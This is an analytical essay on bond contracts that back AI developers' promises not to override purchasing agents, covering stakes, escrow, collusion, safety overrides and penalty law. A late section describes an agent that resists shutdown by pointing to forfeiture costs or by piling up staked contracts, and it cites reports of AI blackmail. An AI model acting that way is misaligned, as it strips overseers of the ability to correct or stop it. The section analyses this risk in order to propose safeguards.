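The bond contract should also make the developer forfeit its stake if it withdraws the evaluator's access. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. This is a strong objection to relying on METR as a public regulator, but the threat of forfeiture could largely meet it in a bond contract.

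The fact-finder would also have to examine both the model and the software around it, where most of the overrides in the table happen. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer of the AI company Hugging Face, warned that an evaluator who tests only the model may miss the effect of that software. A permanent team of six to do this work could easily cost the $2 million a year that better evidence would save on the production-line contract, so one team serving many contracts would make more sense.

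### Who holds the money

If the developer holds its own stake, the supplier has only a promise to pay. Giving the stake to the supplier means the developer has to sue to get it back, even after a year in which it kept its promise. A neutral holder, such as an escrow company or a smart contract, avoids both problems as long as it has no discretion and releases the money only on the fact-finder's decision. The holder should also pass any interest on to the developer. If the developer could otherwise earn 8% and the deposit earns 4%, tying up $45.5 million costs it about $1.8 million a year instead of $3.6 million.

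Bribes would go to the fact-finder, because a holder with no discretion is hardly worth bribing. Sun and colleagues describe this danger for an intermediary that vouches for which parameters an agent is running. The intermediary can safely take a bribe to misreport them, because no single participant can prove that it lied. The developer would gain up to $55.5 million from a false finding in its favor, counting the stake and its other business. A panel whose members the two sides choose separately would be harder to bribe, as would an evaluator whose income depends on a reputation with many suppliers.

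### Paying the supplier

The $45.5 million stake assumed that the forfeit went to an outsider. If the supplier receives the forfeit B and collects it half the time, its $30 million loss from an override falls to 30 − 0.5B million dollars on average. With x as the probability of an override, and the same $10 million gain from a kept promise, the supplier breaks even when

10(1 − x) = (30 − 0.5B)x.

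The stake also determines x, which is e^(−0.5(B + 10)/20) under the same assumptions. Both conditions hold when B is about $28 million. The developer then keeps its promise only about 61% of the time, but the supplier can accept this because it expects some compensation. At 8%, the yearly cost of the stake falls from $3.6 million to about $2.2 million.

Paying the supplier probably improves the evidence too. The supplier is most likely to notice an override, and it has little reason to collect proof if it receives nothing.

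Paying the forfeit to the supplier may make it want an override. If an override is certain to be proved, the supplier ends up with the forfeit, B, minus $30 million after an override and with $10 million after a kept promise, so it prefers the override once B exceeds $40 million. At $28 million it would be $12 million worse off after an override, which should be enough to deter it from provoking one. At $45.5 million it would be $5.5 million better off, and might flood the agent with confusing messages until the developer had to switch it off. Before the supplier has built its production line, it has no $30 million to lose, and even a $28 million forfeit would be worth more than the $10 million it would gain from a kept promise. The amount payable should therefore rise with what the supplier has actually spent.

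A supplier could also fake an override. A stake of any size makes this tempting, because a supplier whose false claim succeeds collects the forfeit on top of its ordinary profit.

Williamson's 1983 article on credible commitments treats a bond as a kind of hostage and discusses its value and danger. In its model, a supplier makes a specialized investment, and a buyer who cancels forfeits a hostage. If the hostage is worth as much to the supplier as the investment, the buyer cancels only when cancelling is efficient. Suppose each $50 valve costs the supplier $30 to make and $20 in tooling, and the developer forfeits $20 for every valve it refuses. If the market price drops to $40, buying elsewhere costs the developer $60 a valve, including the forfeit, so it stays with the supplier. If the price drops to $25, buying elsewhere costs $45, so it leaves. This is efficient because others can now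 sell valves for less than the supplier spends on making them, and the forfeit pays for the tooling. A much larger forfeit would keep the developer buying from the supplier even then.

The holder of a hostage may prefer keeping it to completing the deal. In Williamson's example, a king who loves his two daughters equally has to hand one over. He should send the ugly one, because the captor will be less tempted to keep her. The ideal hostage would therefore be valuable to the developer and worthless to the supplier. Money is worth as much to the supplier as to the developer, which is an argument for sending the forfeit to someone other than the supplier.

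### Paying an outsider or nobody

If the forfeit goes to a charity, the supplier gains nothing by provoking or faking an override. But the supplier also receives nothing when a real override costs it $30 million, which is why the stake has to be $45.5 million.

Sending the forfeited money to a charity gives the developer and the supplier a reason to hide an override. If the supplier finds proof of one and reports it, the developer loses $55.5 million, counting its other business, and the supplier receives nothing. Both are better off if the developer pays the supplier to keep quiet. If they split the $55.5 million evenly, a proven override costs the developer about $27.8 million, and it keeps its promise 50% of the time instead of 75%. The remedy is to let the evaluator report directly to the holder of the money, so that the supplier's silence no longer protects the developer.

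Destroying the money invites the same deal, since the supplier again gets nothing by reporting. But it removes the risk that the developer might befriend or buy off the recipient.

Builders of agent marketplaces were debating this choice in September 2026. ERC-8183 is a draft standard for hiring AI agents through a blockchain. A client puts the price in escrow, a provider submits the work, and a single evaluator decides whether to release the money. Participants in the public discussion largely agreed that providers should also post a bond, and the designs under consideration would destroy the bond if the work went wrong. Moonbeam's *The bond should pay the victim* (2026) argues that the bond should instead go to the harmed party, up to the amount of damage the evaluator finds. Moonbeam is building guarantees for such jobs, so it has an interest in the outcome. It had not yet deployed its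 own contracts.

Moonbeam mainly argues that clients should recover their real losses. It adds that if bonds compensate clients, they can rely on that guarantee to hire agents they don't know, whereas if bonds are only burned, clients are better off avoiding such agents. The cap is meant to stop anyone from profiting from being wronged.

The cap works much better against provoked failures than against faked ones, because a client who invents a failure can invent the damage too. It also limits deterrence, since a developer that gains $80,000 from an override and causes $50,000 of damage still keeps $30,000 even if it pays every time. This matters less for the bonds in this dispute than it would for a non-override promise, because they cover bad work in general, and a provider usually doesn't gain much from bad work.

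Moonbeam also cites participants' figures on how rarely anyone checks the work. One participant reported twelve requests for a resolution across 96,475 registered agents. Many of those agents may never have done a job, so the figure is weak evidence of how often work goes wrong. Moonbeam's conclusion that people skip optional checks still seems right. It recommends making verification the step that releases the money. For a non-override promise, this would mean inspecting routinely rather than waiting for a supplier to complain.

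The parties could also divide the $45.5 million stake, giving the supplier $30 million to cover its loss and an outsider the rest. The developer would have to pay the supplier more than $30 million not to report an override. If the two split the remaining $25.5 million evenly, the developer keeps its promise about 66% of the time, compared with 50% when the outsider gets the whole stake. But the supplier would then receive about $42.8 million, slightly more than the $40 million at which it starts to prefer an override. A divided stake still works better if the evaluator does the reporting instead of the supplier.

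### Private deals with the recipient

The developer may also make a deal with the outsider who would receive the forfeit, much as the seller in Schelling's house example could pay the third party to release the buyer. Economists have studied a close parallel called strategic delegation, in which someone hires an agent partly to influence a rival.

Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, modelled owners who reward their managers partly for sales, which makes the managers produce more than the owners themselves would. Suppose two firms sell the same product, and the profit on each unit is $12 minus $1 for every unit the two firms produce. Owners who run their own firms produce 4 units each and earn $16. If one owner visibly hires a manager whose pay leads the firm to produce 6, the rival does best to cut back to 3. The first owner then earns $18 and the rival $9.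 (Fershtman and Judd let both owners do this, in which case each earns only about $11.50.)

The contract works because the rival can see it and believes it. But once the rival has settled on 3 units, the owner would rather produce 4.5 and earn $20.25, and can do so by secretly changing the manager's pay. A rival that expects this won't cut back. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, showed that in the basic case a hidden contract has no commitment value, and the firms behave as if the owners had never hired anyone. Katz also found exceptions, such as when a manager's dislike of risk limits the contracts an owner can write.

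In the production-line case, the visible contract requires the developer to pay an outsider a penalty, but the two can quietly agree that the outsider will refund it. A supplier that cannot rule out a refund should give the penalty little weight.

Dewatripont (1988), in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, found that a public contract can survive later renegotiation if one side has learned something the other doesn't know. In the production-line example, suppose the developer learns its gain from overriding and then asks the outsider for a release from the $45.5 million penalty. If the outsider also knows the gain, they will make a deal whenever both can benefit from one. The developer then keeps its promise only about 22% of the time, the same as with no stake.

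An outsider that doesn't know the gain has a reason to hold out. Every developer with a gain above $6 million would offer $1 million for a release. But about a third of them have gains so large that they would override anyway and forfeit $22.75 million on average, so refusing the offer is worth about $7.7 million to the outsider. The best single price it could name is $20 million. At that price the developer keeps its promise about 71% of the time, not much below the original 75%. (An outsider that kept lowering its price after each refusal would give away more.)

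The outsider's ignorance of how much the developer would gain from an override protects the penalty only after the developer has learned the amount. When they sign, neither knows it, and nothing stops them from agreeing that the outsider will refund the full penalty for a small fee. The supplier should therefore choose the outsider itself, and choose one that would lose more than the fee if the agreement were discovered.

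Secret refunds used to be hard to enforce because neither side could comfortably go to court. *Breaking Blockchain Rationality with Out-of-Band Collusion* (Zhang, Bastankhah and colleagues, 2023) shows how software could enforce them instead. In its scenario, a blockchain's operators lose deposits or rewards if they cheat. An attacker sets up a smart contract on a second blockchain and deposits a bribe there, and each operator who joins also posts a deposit. Once enough have joined, the contract instructs them to cheat, pays those who obey and destroys the deposits of those who don't. If too few join, everyone gets a refund, so joining carries no risk.

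In this model, honest operation is stable without the bribery contract. With the contract, an operator never does worse by joining, and once all have joined, none gains by leaving. The proof assumes that the second blockchain is secure and can observe the first perfectly. A contract for a refund between two parties could be much simpler, since it would only have to check that the forfeit had arrived. The tools that let a developer bind itself to a supplier would also let it bind an outsider to return the money.

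### Why a bond is more than an offer to pay

Jackson and Wilkie (2005), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, studied players who can make binding promises to pay each other before a game begins. They found that the result is often inefficient even when everyone is fully informed and contracts cost nothing, so such promises may not remove the need for separate holders and recipients.

In one prisoner's dilemma, both players get 2 if they cooperate and 0 if they cheat. A player who cheats a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the victim with −1. Suppose each promises to pay the other 3 for cheating a cooperator. Cheating a cooperator then yields 1, less than the 2 from cooperating, so both should cooperate. But one player can do better by replacing that promise with an offer to pay the other 1.1 for cooperating while being cheated. The other player then cooperates, because that leaves it with 0.1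 and cheating back would leave it with 0. The player who changed the offer gets 2.9. Since either player can do this, no pair of such promises sustains cooperation in this game.

The trick works because each player's promise is binding regardless of what the other promises. A bond can prevent this by taking effect only once both sides have signed and posted what they owe. If one player posts nothing, neither is bound. With both bonds of 3 in place, the same trick would yield 4 − 3 − 1.1 = −0.1. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that jointly agreed contracts can sustain any outcome that all players prefer to an equilibrium of the original game. In the paper's tests, language models consistently cheated in the original games, and such contracts were among the most effective remedies.

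The production-line contract is easier still, because the supplier invests first and only the developer is tempted to cheat afterwards. The supplier can refuse to build until the stake is in place. The developer can later offer money to get out, but that offer is harmless if the supplier receives the forfeit. Suppose the developer would gain $50 million by leaving the contract and the supplier would lose $40 million. Any payment between those figures leaves both better off than if the agent had kept its promise, and the developer can pay it openly.

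## When a penalty deters an override that safety requires

A stake large enough to keep a developer from leaving a contract for profit also makes it expensive to stop a dangerous agent. Suppose the purchasing agent in the production-line example begins to behave in a way that could damage other companies. Stopping it would be a safety override, and the developer would forfeit its stake just as if it had left for a better price. (The contract could exempt safety overrides, but the developer might then pass off a profitable exit as a safety measure.)

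Let H be the expected harm that the override would prevent, counting everyone who might suffer it. Let s be the share of that harm that the developer would bear itself, through damage to its own business and claims it would have to pay. Let D be what the supplier loses from the override. People as a whole are better off with the override if H is greater than D. The developer, if it looks only at its own money, stops the agent only if sH is greater than B + L, which means

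H > (B + L)/s.

The probability of proof, p, does not appear here because a developer that stops an agent for safety normally does so openly. It has to warn users, and perhaps regulators, so the supplier is almost certain to find out. A developer that overrides for profit can try to hide the override, and in the running example it escapes the penalty half the time.

With a stake of $45.5 million, $10 million of other business at risk and a tenth of any harm falling on the developer (s = 0.1), the developer overrides the agent only if the expected harm exceeds $555 million. For society as a whole, the override is worthwhile once the expected harm exceeds about $30 million, which is the supplier's loss, or $40 million counting the $10 million profit it would have made. If a test suggests a 5% chance that the agent will cause $5 billion of harm, the expected harm is $250 million. The developer's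 share is $25 million, less than the $55.5 million it would lose by stopping the agent, so it leaves the agent running. It would act only if the probability passed about 11%, although 0.6% would be enough to justify the override for society.

Customers might forgive a safety override, in which case L would be zero. The developer would then act at $455 million, which is still far too late.

The table gives the expected harm at which the developer stops the agent, with L at $10 million throughout.

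| Stake | s = 0.05 | s = 0.1 | s = 0.3 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200m | $100m | $33m | $10m |
| $20.8m | $616m | $308m | $103m | $31m |
| $45.5m | $1,110m | $555m | $185m | $56m |
| $100.9m | $2,218m | $1,109m | $370m | $111m |

A developer that bears only a tenth of the harm waits too long to override even without a stake, because it fears for its other business. A stake makes this problem several times worse. A developer that bears all the harm and has staked nothing overrides too readily, stopping the agent to prevent $10 million of harm at a cost of $30 million to the supplier. Nobody knows the developer's share of the harm, s, in advance, and 0.1 is only an assumption. The share could be much lower if the victims are strangers who cannot trace the harm to the agent.

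The stake of $20.8 million was sufficient when the supplier could prove 90% of overrides. Better evidence therefore helps with safety as well as cost, because a supplier that catches most hidden overrides needs only a smaller penalty, which also makes open overrides less expensive.

### The heavier charge on open overrides

A hidden override costs the developer $27.75 million on average, half as much as an open one. So if the expected harm is between about $278 million and $555 million, the developer will fix the agent only if it can do so in secret. It might retrain the agent and call the change a routine update. Retraining takes longer than switching the agent off, and other companies with similar agents get no warning.

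*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1991) describes a remedy for a similar problem in law enforcement. In its model, an authority examines people with some probability and fines those who have done harm. If people can instead report themselves and pay what they would otherwise have paid in fines on average, or slightly less, they will report. They have as much reason as before to avoid the harmful act, and the authority no longer has to look for those who confess.

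In the production-line contract, a developer that reports its own override should lose $27.75 million in total. Since $10 million of that is lost business, the forfeit should be $17.75 million, and the full $45.5 million should apply only to overrides the developer conceals. The supplier's confidence stays at 75%, because a developer tempted by profit faces the same average cost whether it reports the override or conceals it. But the developer now stops a dangerous agent once the expected harm reaches about $278 million, instead of $555 million.

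This is the cheapest of the remedies, and I can see no reason for a bond contract to omit it.

The contract needs a short deadline for the report, such as one day after the override. Otherwise the developer could wait to see whether the supplier suspected anything, and report the override only when it was about to be caught.

### Charging only what the supplier loses

The theory of efficient breach, which applies the logic of Williamson's valve example to damages in general, suggests a reason to make the charge smaller still. *Efficient Breach* (Klass, 2014) gives the example of a seller who makes goods for $8 a unit and has promised them to a buyer for $10. The buyer expects a profit of $2. If the seller owes the buyer only that $2 for breaking the contract, it will break it for a third party's offer of $13 but not for one of $11.

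Damages of this size are called expectation damages, because they put the victim where it expected to be if the other side had performed. For the supplier they come to $40 million, only slightly less than the existing stake. Since the developer would also lose $10 million of business, it would still wait to override until the expected harm reached $500 million.

The theory fails here because expectation damages make the developer count the supplier's loss in full, while it still counts only a tenth of the harm to everyone else. The developer would override at $30 million of expected harm only if doing so cost it no more than $3 million in total, and the lost business alone exceeds that.

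A more detailed contract might not help. *Damage Measures for Breach of Contract* (Shavell, 1980) treats damages as a substitute for a contract that covers every contingency, which is usually too expensive to write. But even if the developer and the supplier could foresee every danger, they would write the contract to suit themselves, and outsiders at risk from the agent would have no say in it.

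Bargaining has the same problem. Klass notes that a seller can pay the buyer for a release even when damages are too high, so the goods may still go to the best user. At the 5% risk, the developer would pay at most $25 million for a release, and the supplier would want at least $40 million. They could agree only if the expected harm reached $400 million and they had time to negotiate before the agent did any damage.

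Klass adds that few economists still defend the simple theory. One refinement is to price some breaches and punish others. A price works when a court can measure the harm from a breach but cannot tell whether the breach was desirable. Punishment is better for conduct that is hardly ever desirable, such as breaking a duty to keep records or permit audits. The supplier's loss from an override is fairly easy to estimate, but an outsider may never know whether the agent was really dangerous. This distinction supports charging the developer a moderate price for an override it reports and a much higher one for an override it hides.

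The payment for a disclosed override cannot cover the supplier's full loss unless the penalty for hiding one is very large. If a developer that discloses an override forfeits $40 million and loses $10 million in business, it will disclose only if hiding the override would cost it at least $50 million on average. If a hidden override has an even chance of being proven, and proof would also lose the developer $10 million in business, the penalty for hiding it must be at least $90 million.

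### Caps, pauses and shorter promises

A cap is easier to administer but makes the promise less credible. To make the developer act on the 5% risk, the contract would have to cap the forfeit at just under $15 million. If the cap also covered hidden overrides, the developer would keep its promise only about 46% of the time. If the cap covered only reported overrides, and the developer still forfeited the full $45.5 million for a hidden one, it would keep its promise about 71% of the time. A cap should therefore apply only to overrides that the developer reports.

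The contract could also let the developer pause its agent for free and charge it only for a lasting change. A pause gives the developer time to investigate, which can matter more than the size of the charge. Suppose the developer halts the agent for two weeks, long enough for its engineers to establish whether the 5% risk is real. If there is no danger, the agent resumes its orders. If there is, the expected harm rises to $5 billion and the developer's share to $500 million, so it will forfeit $55.5 million to keep the agent switched off. The developer makes the right choice in both cases, even with the full stake in place.

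It works less well when the investigation is inconclusive. If two weeks of tests raise the probability only from 5% to 10%, the developer's share is $50 million, and it restarts the agent.

The developer could abuse free pauses by halting the agent whenever a better price appeared. If the gain from leaving the contract accrues evenly over a year, 30 free days would be worth about $1.6 million on average, compared with $20 million for leaving. The contract could recover most of this by requiring the developer to make up the missed orders. It could also let the developer's employees place the orders by hand during a pause, so that the supplier would hardly notice. Carrying out the commitment by hand does not help when the commitment itself is dangerous, for example if the agent has promised computing capacity to a customer who is using it to attack hospitals.

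The design of the pause matters too, as nuclear regulators recognized in a similar setting. Some US states rewarded or penalized utilities according to how much electricity their reactors produced. In *Possible Safety Impacts of Economic Performance Incentives*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1991) worried that a utility might rush its work or delay a maintenance shutdown to meet a target. It was most concerned about short measuring periods and sharp thresholds, where narrowly missing a target costs a great deal. It recommended a fairly broad "null zone" with no rewards or penalties, and suggested averaging performance over three or four years. The commission believed that these programs had little effect on safety at the time, and most of the state regulators who commented denied that sensible programs did any harm. Its advice was therefore a precaution based on reasoning rather than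 on a record of accidents.

The free days in a bond contract are a null zone. If the developer lost its whole stake on day 31, the zone would end in a sharp threshold, and the developer's engineers would be under great pressure to declare the agent safe on day 30. It would be better to charge $500,000 a day after the free period, reaching the full $45.5 million after 91 days of charges. With s at 0.1, the developer would then extend the pause by a day whenever that prevented at least $5 million of expected harm. Letting the developer carry unused free days into later years would also reduce the pressure.

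Shorter promises need smaller stakes. If the average gain from overriding is proportional to the length of the promise, it is $5 million for a quarter instead of $20 million for a year. The supplier can then have 75% confidence in the promise with a stake of $3.9 million, and the developer stops a dangerous agent once the expected harm reaches $139 million. But the supplier needs a year of orders to pay for its production line, and a developer that declines to renew after three months forfeits nothing. Short promises therefore suit suppliers that can sell the same goods to someone else.

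Narrow promises have fewer drawbacks. A developer that promises to order 1,000 valves a month can retrain its agent as often as it likes, provided the orders arrive. If it instead promises not to change the agent, it owes a penalty for every safety repair, including those that don't affect the supplier.

### Making the developer bear more of the harm

All of these remedies reduce what the developer pays for an override, at least in some circumstances. Liability for failing to override raises s instead. If the developer had to pay for half the harm it could have prevented, it would override at $111 million of expected harm instead of $555 million. The supplier would see more safety overrides, but the developer would have no more reason to override for profit, so the stake would deter opportunistic overrides just as well as before.

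Even with full liability, the developer would not stop the agent until the expected harm reached $55.5 million, because the penalty for stopping it is larger than the supplier's loss. The developer also can't pay out more than it has. Suppose it is worth $1 billion and is liable for everything. A 5% chance of causing $5 billion of harm is then, for the developer, a 5% chance of losing $1 billion, which is an expected loss of $50 million. It would still rather take that risk than pay $55.5 million to stop the agent. Liability is therefore weakest for the largest harms, where hesitation would do the most damage.

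Liability could also discourage the developer from looking for problems if victims had to prove that the developer knew about the danger. An outside evaluator with access to the agent would make it harder for the developer to remain ignorant.

The developer could instead give the decision to a safety officer whose pay and budget were unaffected by the stake. The officer would have orders to stop the agent whenever the expected harm exceeded the supplier's loss. The company would still forfeit the stake, so its managers would gain nothing by pressing the officer to help them out of an unprofitable contract. In principle, this corrects the developer's hesitation and leaves its promise almost as credible as before.

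Boeing's 737 MAX airliner gives reason to think that a penalty could deter a step that safety requires. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* (2020) on the aircraft describes a 2011 contract in which Boeing promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if pilots could not fly the MAX and its predecessor interchangeably "due to any reason". The contract made no exception for training that safety required. A requirement for simulator training would have cost Boeing nearly $400 million, counting the aircraft that Southwest had an option to buy.

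In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS, a new flight-control system, activated wrongly, and found the result catastrophic. Boeing did not give this finding to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and it kept pressing for pilot training that did not require a simulator. MCAS later played a key role in two crashes that killed 346 people.

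The payment to Southwest was only one of several pressures. Boeing had sold the MAX to other airlines on the same promise, and there were too few simulators to train every pilot quickly. The program's two most senior officials told the committee they were largely unaware of the Southwest contract. If so, they were already separated from the penalty, but this made little difference because avoiding simulator training had become a design objective of the aircraft. An AI company's safety officer might likewise never see the bond contract but still have instructions to keep the agent running 99.9% of the time.

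A duty to the public was not enough either. Some Boeing employees did certification work on the FAA's behalf and were required to uphold the public's interests. Boeing staff hoped to avoid extra certification and training by describing MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an older system, and one of these employees approved the plan. An officer whom the developer cannot dismiss or promote would be a better choice, as would an outside evaluator with authority to order a pause.

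### Whether a price is safer than giving up control

The best argument for a stake is that the developer can still stop the agent. If the developer discovers that its agent is certain to cause $5 billion of harm, it will pay $55.5 million to stop it. If it had instead made the promise credible by building an agent that nobody could correct, it could not prevent the harm. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that some commitments are credible only to the extent that people cannot intervene, which encourages people to hand control to machines. Their example is the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, built to guarantee a nuclear launch even if the country's leaders were incapacitated.

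The argument against a stake is that developers are seldom certain of a danger, and one who would lose money by overriding the agent will wait for more evidence. Suppose the risk of the $5 billion harm starts very low and doubles every week as reports come in. The developer should act when the risk reaches 0.6%, but waits until it reaches 11%, a little over four weeks later. The agent may do the damage during those weeks, even though the off switch works throughout.

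People hesitate to intervene even when they face no penalty. Hammond and colleagues describe an automated US missile defense system that shot down a British plane in 2003, killing both people on board. Its operators had one minute to override it and decided to trust the system. No penalty deterred them, so the case is not evidence about bonds, but it suggests that the model is too optimistic in assuming that a developer acts as soon as the numbers favor it. A penalty would add to people's existing reluctance to intervene.

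The two arguments differ because an agent with a stake behind it is safer than one nobody can correct, but more dangerous than one its developer can correct without penalty. The added danger depends mostly on what the agent could do. If a purchasing agent's worst failure would cause $60 million of expected harm, a developer that fails to stop it leaves people at most $30 million worse off than they should be. A flat charge on every override is hard to defend for an agent that could cause billions of dollars of harm. Its developer should be able to pause it without penalty and pay less for overrides it reports itself, and the supplier should accept somewhat less confidence in the developer's promise.

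### An agent that knows about the stake

The stake also changes what an agent can learn from its developer's behavior. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) analyzes a robot that can disable its own off switch. The robot has a reason to leave the switch alone if it is unsure what people want and treats a person's decision to press it as information about that. The paper does not consider a penalty for pressing the switch, but its logic implies that a penalty would make the person's choice less reliable evidence of what they want. Without a penalty, an agent can take its developer's silence as some evidence that its plan is acceptable. With the $45.5 million stake, silence may mean only that the expected harm is below $555 million. An agent that wants to defer to its developer should know about the stake so that it doesn't mistake silence for approval.

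An agent that wants to keep running could use the same knowledge to pressure its developer. Hudson cites evidence that AI models may resort to blackmail to avoid a shutdown. An agent backed by a bond would not need blackmail, since it could truthfully remind its developer that stopping it would cost $55.5 million. It could also tell the supplier about any override, which would make the forfeit nearly certain.

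The agent could make shutdown even more expensive by making more promises. If it had ten contracts like the supplier's, each with its own stake, the developer would forfeit $455 million by shutting it down. With $10 million of lost business, the total cost would be $465 million, and the developer would act only if the expected harm exceeded $4.65 billion. It would leave the agent running even if the agent had a 90% chance of causing $5 billion of harm, because the expected harm would be $4.5 billion.

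This could happen without scheming, because a good purchasing agent will sign many contracts. Hudson's method for building agents that accept correction would remove the motive to sign contracts as protection against correction. But Hudson notes that the method does not strictly discourage actions that prevent updates without the agent losing anything, and signing a contract that already makes sense for business reasons could be such an action.

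The developer could limit its exposure by backing all ten contracts with a single stake of $45.5 million. That would bring the threshold back to $555 million, but it would make the promises much less credible. If the gains from breaking the ten promises rise and fall together, they average $200 million, and the developer would keep its promises only about 13% of the time. A better safeguard is to require a person to approve each new stake after considering what it would cost to shut the agent down with all of its contracts in force.

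## Whether courts would enforce the penalty

A court might not make a developer pay for overriding its agent, though the calculations so far have assumed that a developer who is caught will have to. Courts in England, the United States and other common-law countries distrust a sum meant to frighten a party into performing, which is the purpose of a stake. The stake's size depends on what the developer could gain and how likely it is to get away with the override, so it may be much larger than the supplier's loss.

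In the UK Supreme Court's *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015), Lords Neuberger and Sumption trace the courts' distrust of penalties to the sixteenth century, when people often secured a promise with a bond for a fixed sum that lapsed if they performed. The holder could sue for the whole sum without proving any loss. Judges in Chancery, a separate court that could soften the strict law, came to treat the bond as security only and limited the holder to damages, interest and costs. By the end of the eighteenth century the ordinary courts were doing the same. A bond backing a promise not to override an AI agent would use the same device that the rule against penalties was created to restrain.

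### The American test

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* summarizes contract law, and American judges often follow it. Section 356 lets the parties fix damages in advance only at an amount that is reasonable given the anticipated or actual loss and the difficulty of proving that loss. An unreasonably large amount is an unenforceable penalty. A separate subsection makes a bond unenforceable to the extent that it exceeds the actual loss. Under either rule, the supplier can still recover its actual loss.

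Suppose the $45.5 million stake in the production-line contract is payable to the supplier. The supplier's expectation damages are $40 million, which is more than the $30 million it loses in an override, so the stake is about 14% too high rather than about 50%. A court might well accept an honest estimate that was off by that much.

The $45.5 million penalty is hard to defend because it was not based on an estimate of the supplier's loss. It is so high because half of all overrides would go unproved. Section 356 allows for difficulty in proving loss, but the supplier's loss is recorded in its own accounts. The supplier struggles to prove the breach, and the section makes no allowance for that.

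A flat sum is also vulnerable because the supplier's loss shrinks as the contract runs. The federal appeals judge Posner (1985) described this problem in *Lake River Corp. v. Carborundum Co*, an Illinois dispute that closely resembles the valve contract. Carborundum made an abrasive powder for steelmaking and had Lake River install an $89,000 system to bag it. In return, Carborundum guaranteed to ship at least 22,500 tons over three years, or pay the bagging price for any shortfall. Demand for steel then collapsed, Carborundum shipped only 12,000 tons, and Lake River billed it $241,000 for the rest.

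The court held that this was a penalty. Lake River had expected a profit of $107,000 from the whole contract. If Carborundum had shipped nothing, Lake River would have collected $533,000 after spending $89,000, a gain of $444,000. The gain would have been about $260,000 at the point where Carborundum actually stopped, and $141,000 even if it had stopped 90% of the way through the contract. The formula ignored the bagging costs that Lake River no longer had, so the damages always exceeded the loss.

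Posner was reluctant to reach this result, but the federal court had to apply Illinois law. He thought the guarantee had made Carborundum's promise more credible, and that some valuable contracts might not be signed unless a party was willing to accept such a clause. He reasoned that competent companies would agree to a penalty only if its benefits exceeded its costs, including the cost of discouraging an efficient breach. He found it odd that courts should show "parental solicitude for large corporations". A supplier defending its stake would make the same arguments, but the clause was unenforceable under Illinois law despite them.

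A stake that starts at $40 million and declines with each delivery, like the one suggested for the valve contract, would partly answer the objection. The decline need not weaken the promise. If the developer's average gain from overriding also falls in proportion to the time remaining, the developer keeps its promise about 71% of the time at the start and about 86% of the time with three months left. The rate rises because the developer's $10 million of other business is still at risk.

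The table shows how much credibility the supplier loses if a court lets it recover only its $40 million loss at the start of the contract. As before, the table assumes that the supplier can prove half of all overrides.

| Average gain from overriding | Agreed stake | Confidence with the agreed stake | Confidence if the court allows $40m |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20m | $45.5m | 75% | 71% |
| $20m | $73.2m | 87.5% | 71% |
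| $40m | $100.9m | 75% | 46% |

In the first row, a supplier that receives the forfeit itself and only wants to break even needs a stake of about $28 million. That is less than its loss, so the penalty rule would hardly affect the supplier. The rule matters most when the developer has far more to gain than the supplier has to lose, which is also when the supplier most needs a large stake.

It also threatens the best safety remedy, which was to charge the developer less for an override it reports than for one it hides. The supplier's basic loss is the same in both cases, so an American court would ask what additional harm the concealment caused. If the developer already pays the full $40 million for a reported override, the supplier could hardly present the $90 million charge for a hidden one as compensation.

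Since valves are goods, sales law may treat the supplier slightly better. Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 2-718*, that state's version of a uniform American rule, courts also consider how hard it would be to get an adequate remedy in some other way. The supplier could argue that no judge would supervise the retraining of an AI agent.

### England, France and Germany

English law is much more favorable. According to the UK Supreme Court, a sum payable on breach is a penalty only if it is "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" of the innocent party in performance. That interest can go beyond compensation. An aim to deter does not make a clause unlawful, but merely punishing the other party is not a legitimate interest. When both sides have good lawyers and similar bargaining power, the court starts from a strong presumption that they are the best judges of what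 is legitimate.

The sums in the case were close to the stake in the example. Talal El Makdessi had sold much of his stake in the largest advertising group in the Middle East and promised not to compete with it. If he broke that promise, he would lose up to $44.2 million of the price. He later admitted that he had stayed involved with a competitor, and the company settled its own claim against him for $500,000. The court still upheld the clause, because the buyer had paid largely for goodwill that depended on Makdessi's loyalty, and no one could measure the value of that loyalty by adding up the losses from particular breaches.

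The supplier has a similar argument. It would not have built a production line without confidence in the developer's promise, and after an override in one month it cannot rely on the agent in the next. It can also point out that it will prove only half of all overrides, so a $45.5 million forfeit pays it an average of $22.75 million per override, which is less than it loses. An English court would probably enforce the stake. The supplier should be a little cautious about relying on Makdessi's case, because the judges treated his clause mainly as a term fixing the price of the shares, whereas a forfeit for overriding an agent is more obviously a remedy for breach.

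French courts enforce penalties but can adjust them. Article 1231-5 of the Civil Code allows a court to reduce a penalty that is "manifestly excessive" (in the French Ministry of Justice's English version), even if nobody asks it to, and the parties cannot waive this power. A stake of one and a half times the loss might not be manifestly excessive. But the court can also reduce a penalty in proportion to the benefit the supplier has already received. After six months of orders, it could reduce the $45.5 million stake to about $22.75 million.

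Under French law, the developer owes no penalty until the supplier has formally demanded performance, unless the failure to perform is permanent. This would help a developer that had paused its agent to investigate a danger, because it could restart the orders before the penalty fell due.

In Germany, enforcement depends on who made the promise. Section 343 of the Civil Code (*Title 4. Earnest, contractual penalty*) lets a court reduce a disproportionately high penalty after weighing every legitimate interest of the creditor. Section 348 of the Commercial Code (*§ 348 HGB*) removes this protection for merchants who promise a penalty in the course of business. A company developing AI would normally count as a merchant.

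Even merchants have some protection against extreme penalties. Rieble (2009), in *"Kinderwärmekissen" und Vertragsstrafendogmatik*, discusses two companies that had promised to stop selling a children's heating pad, which cost about 13.50 marks, or pay a penalty of 15,000 marks for each one sold. They later got permission to sell their remaining stock during a three-month window, but sold about 7,000 pads before it opened and faced a penalty of more than €53 million. Germany's Federal Court of Justice cut this to at most €200,000 under the general duty of good faith. It suggested that a merchant might have to pay up to twice what would be appropriate under section 343.

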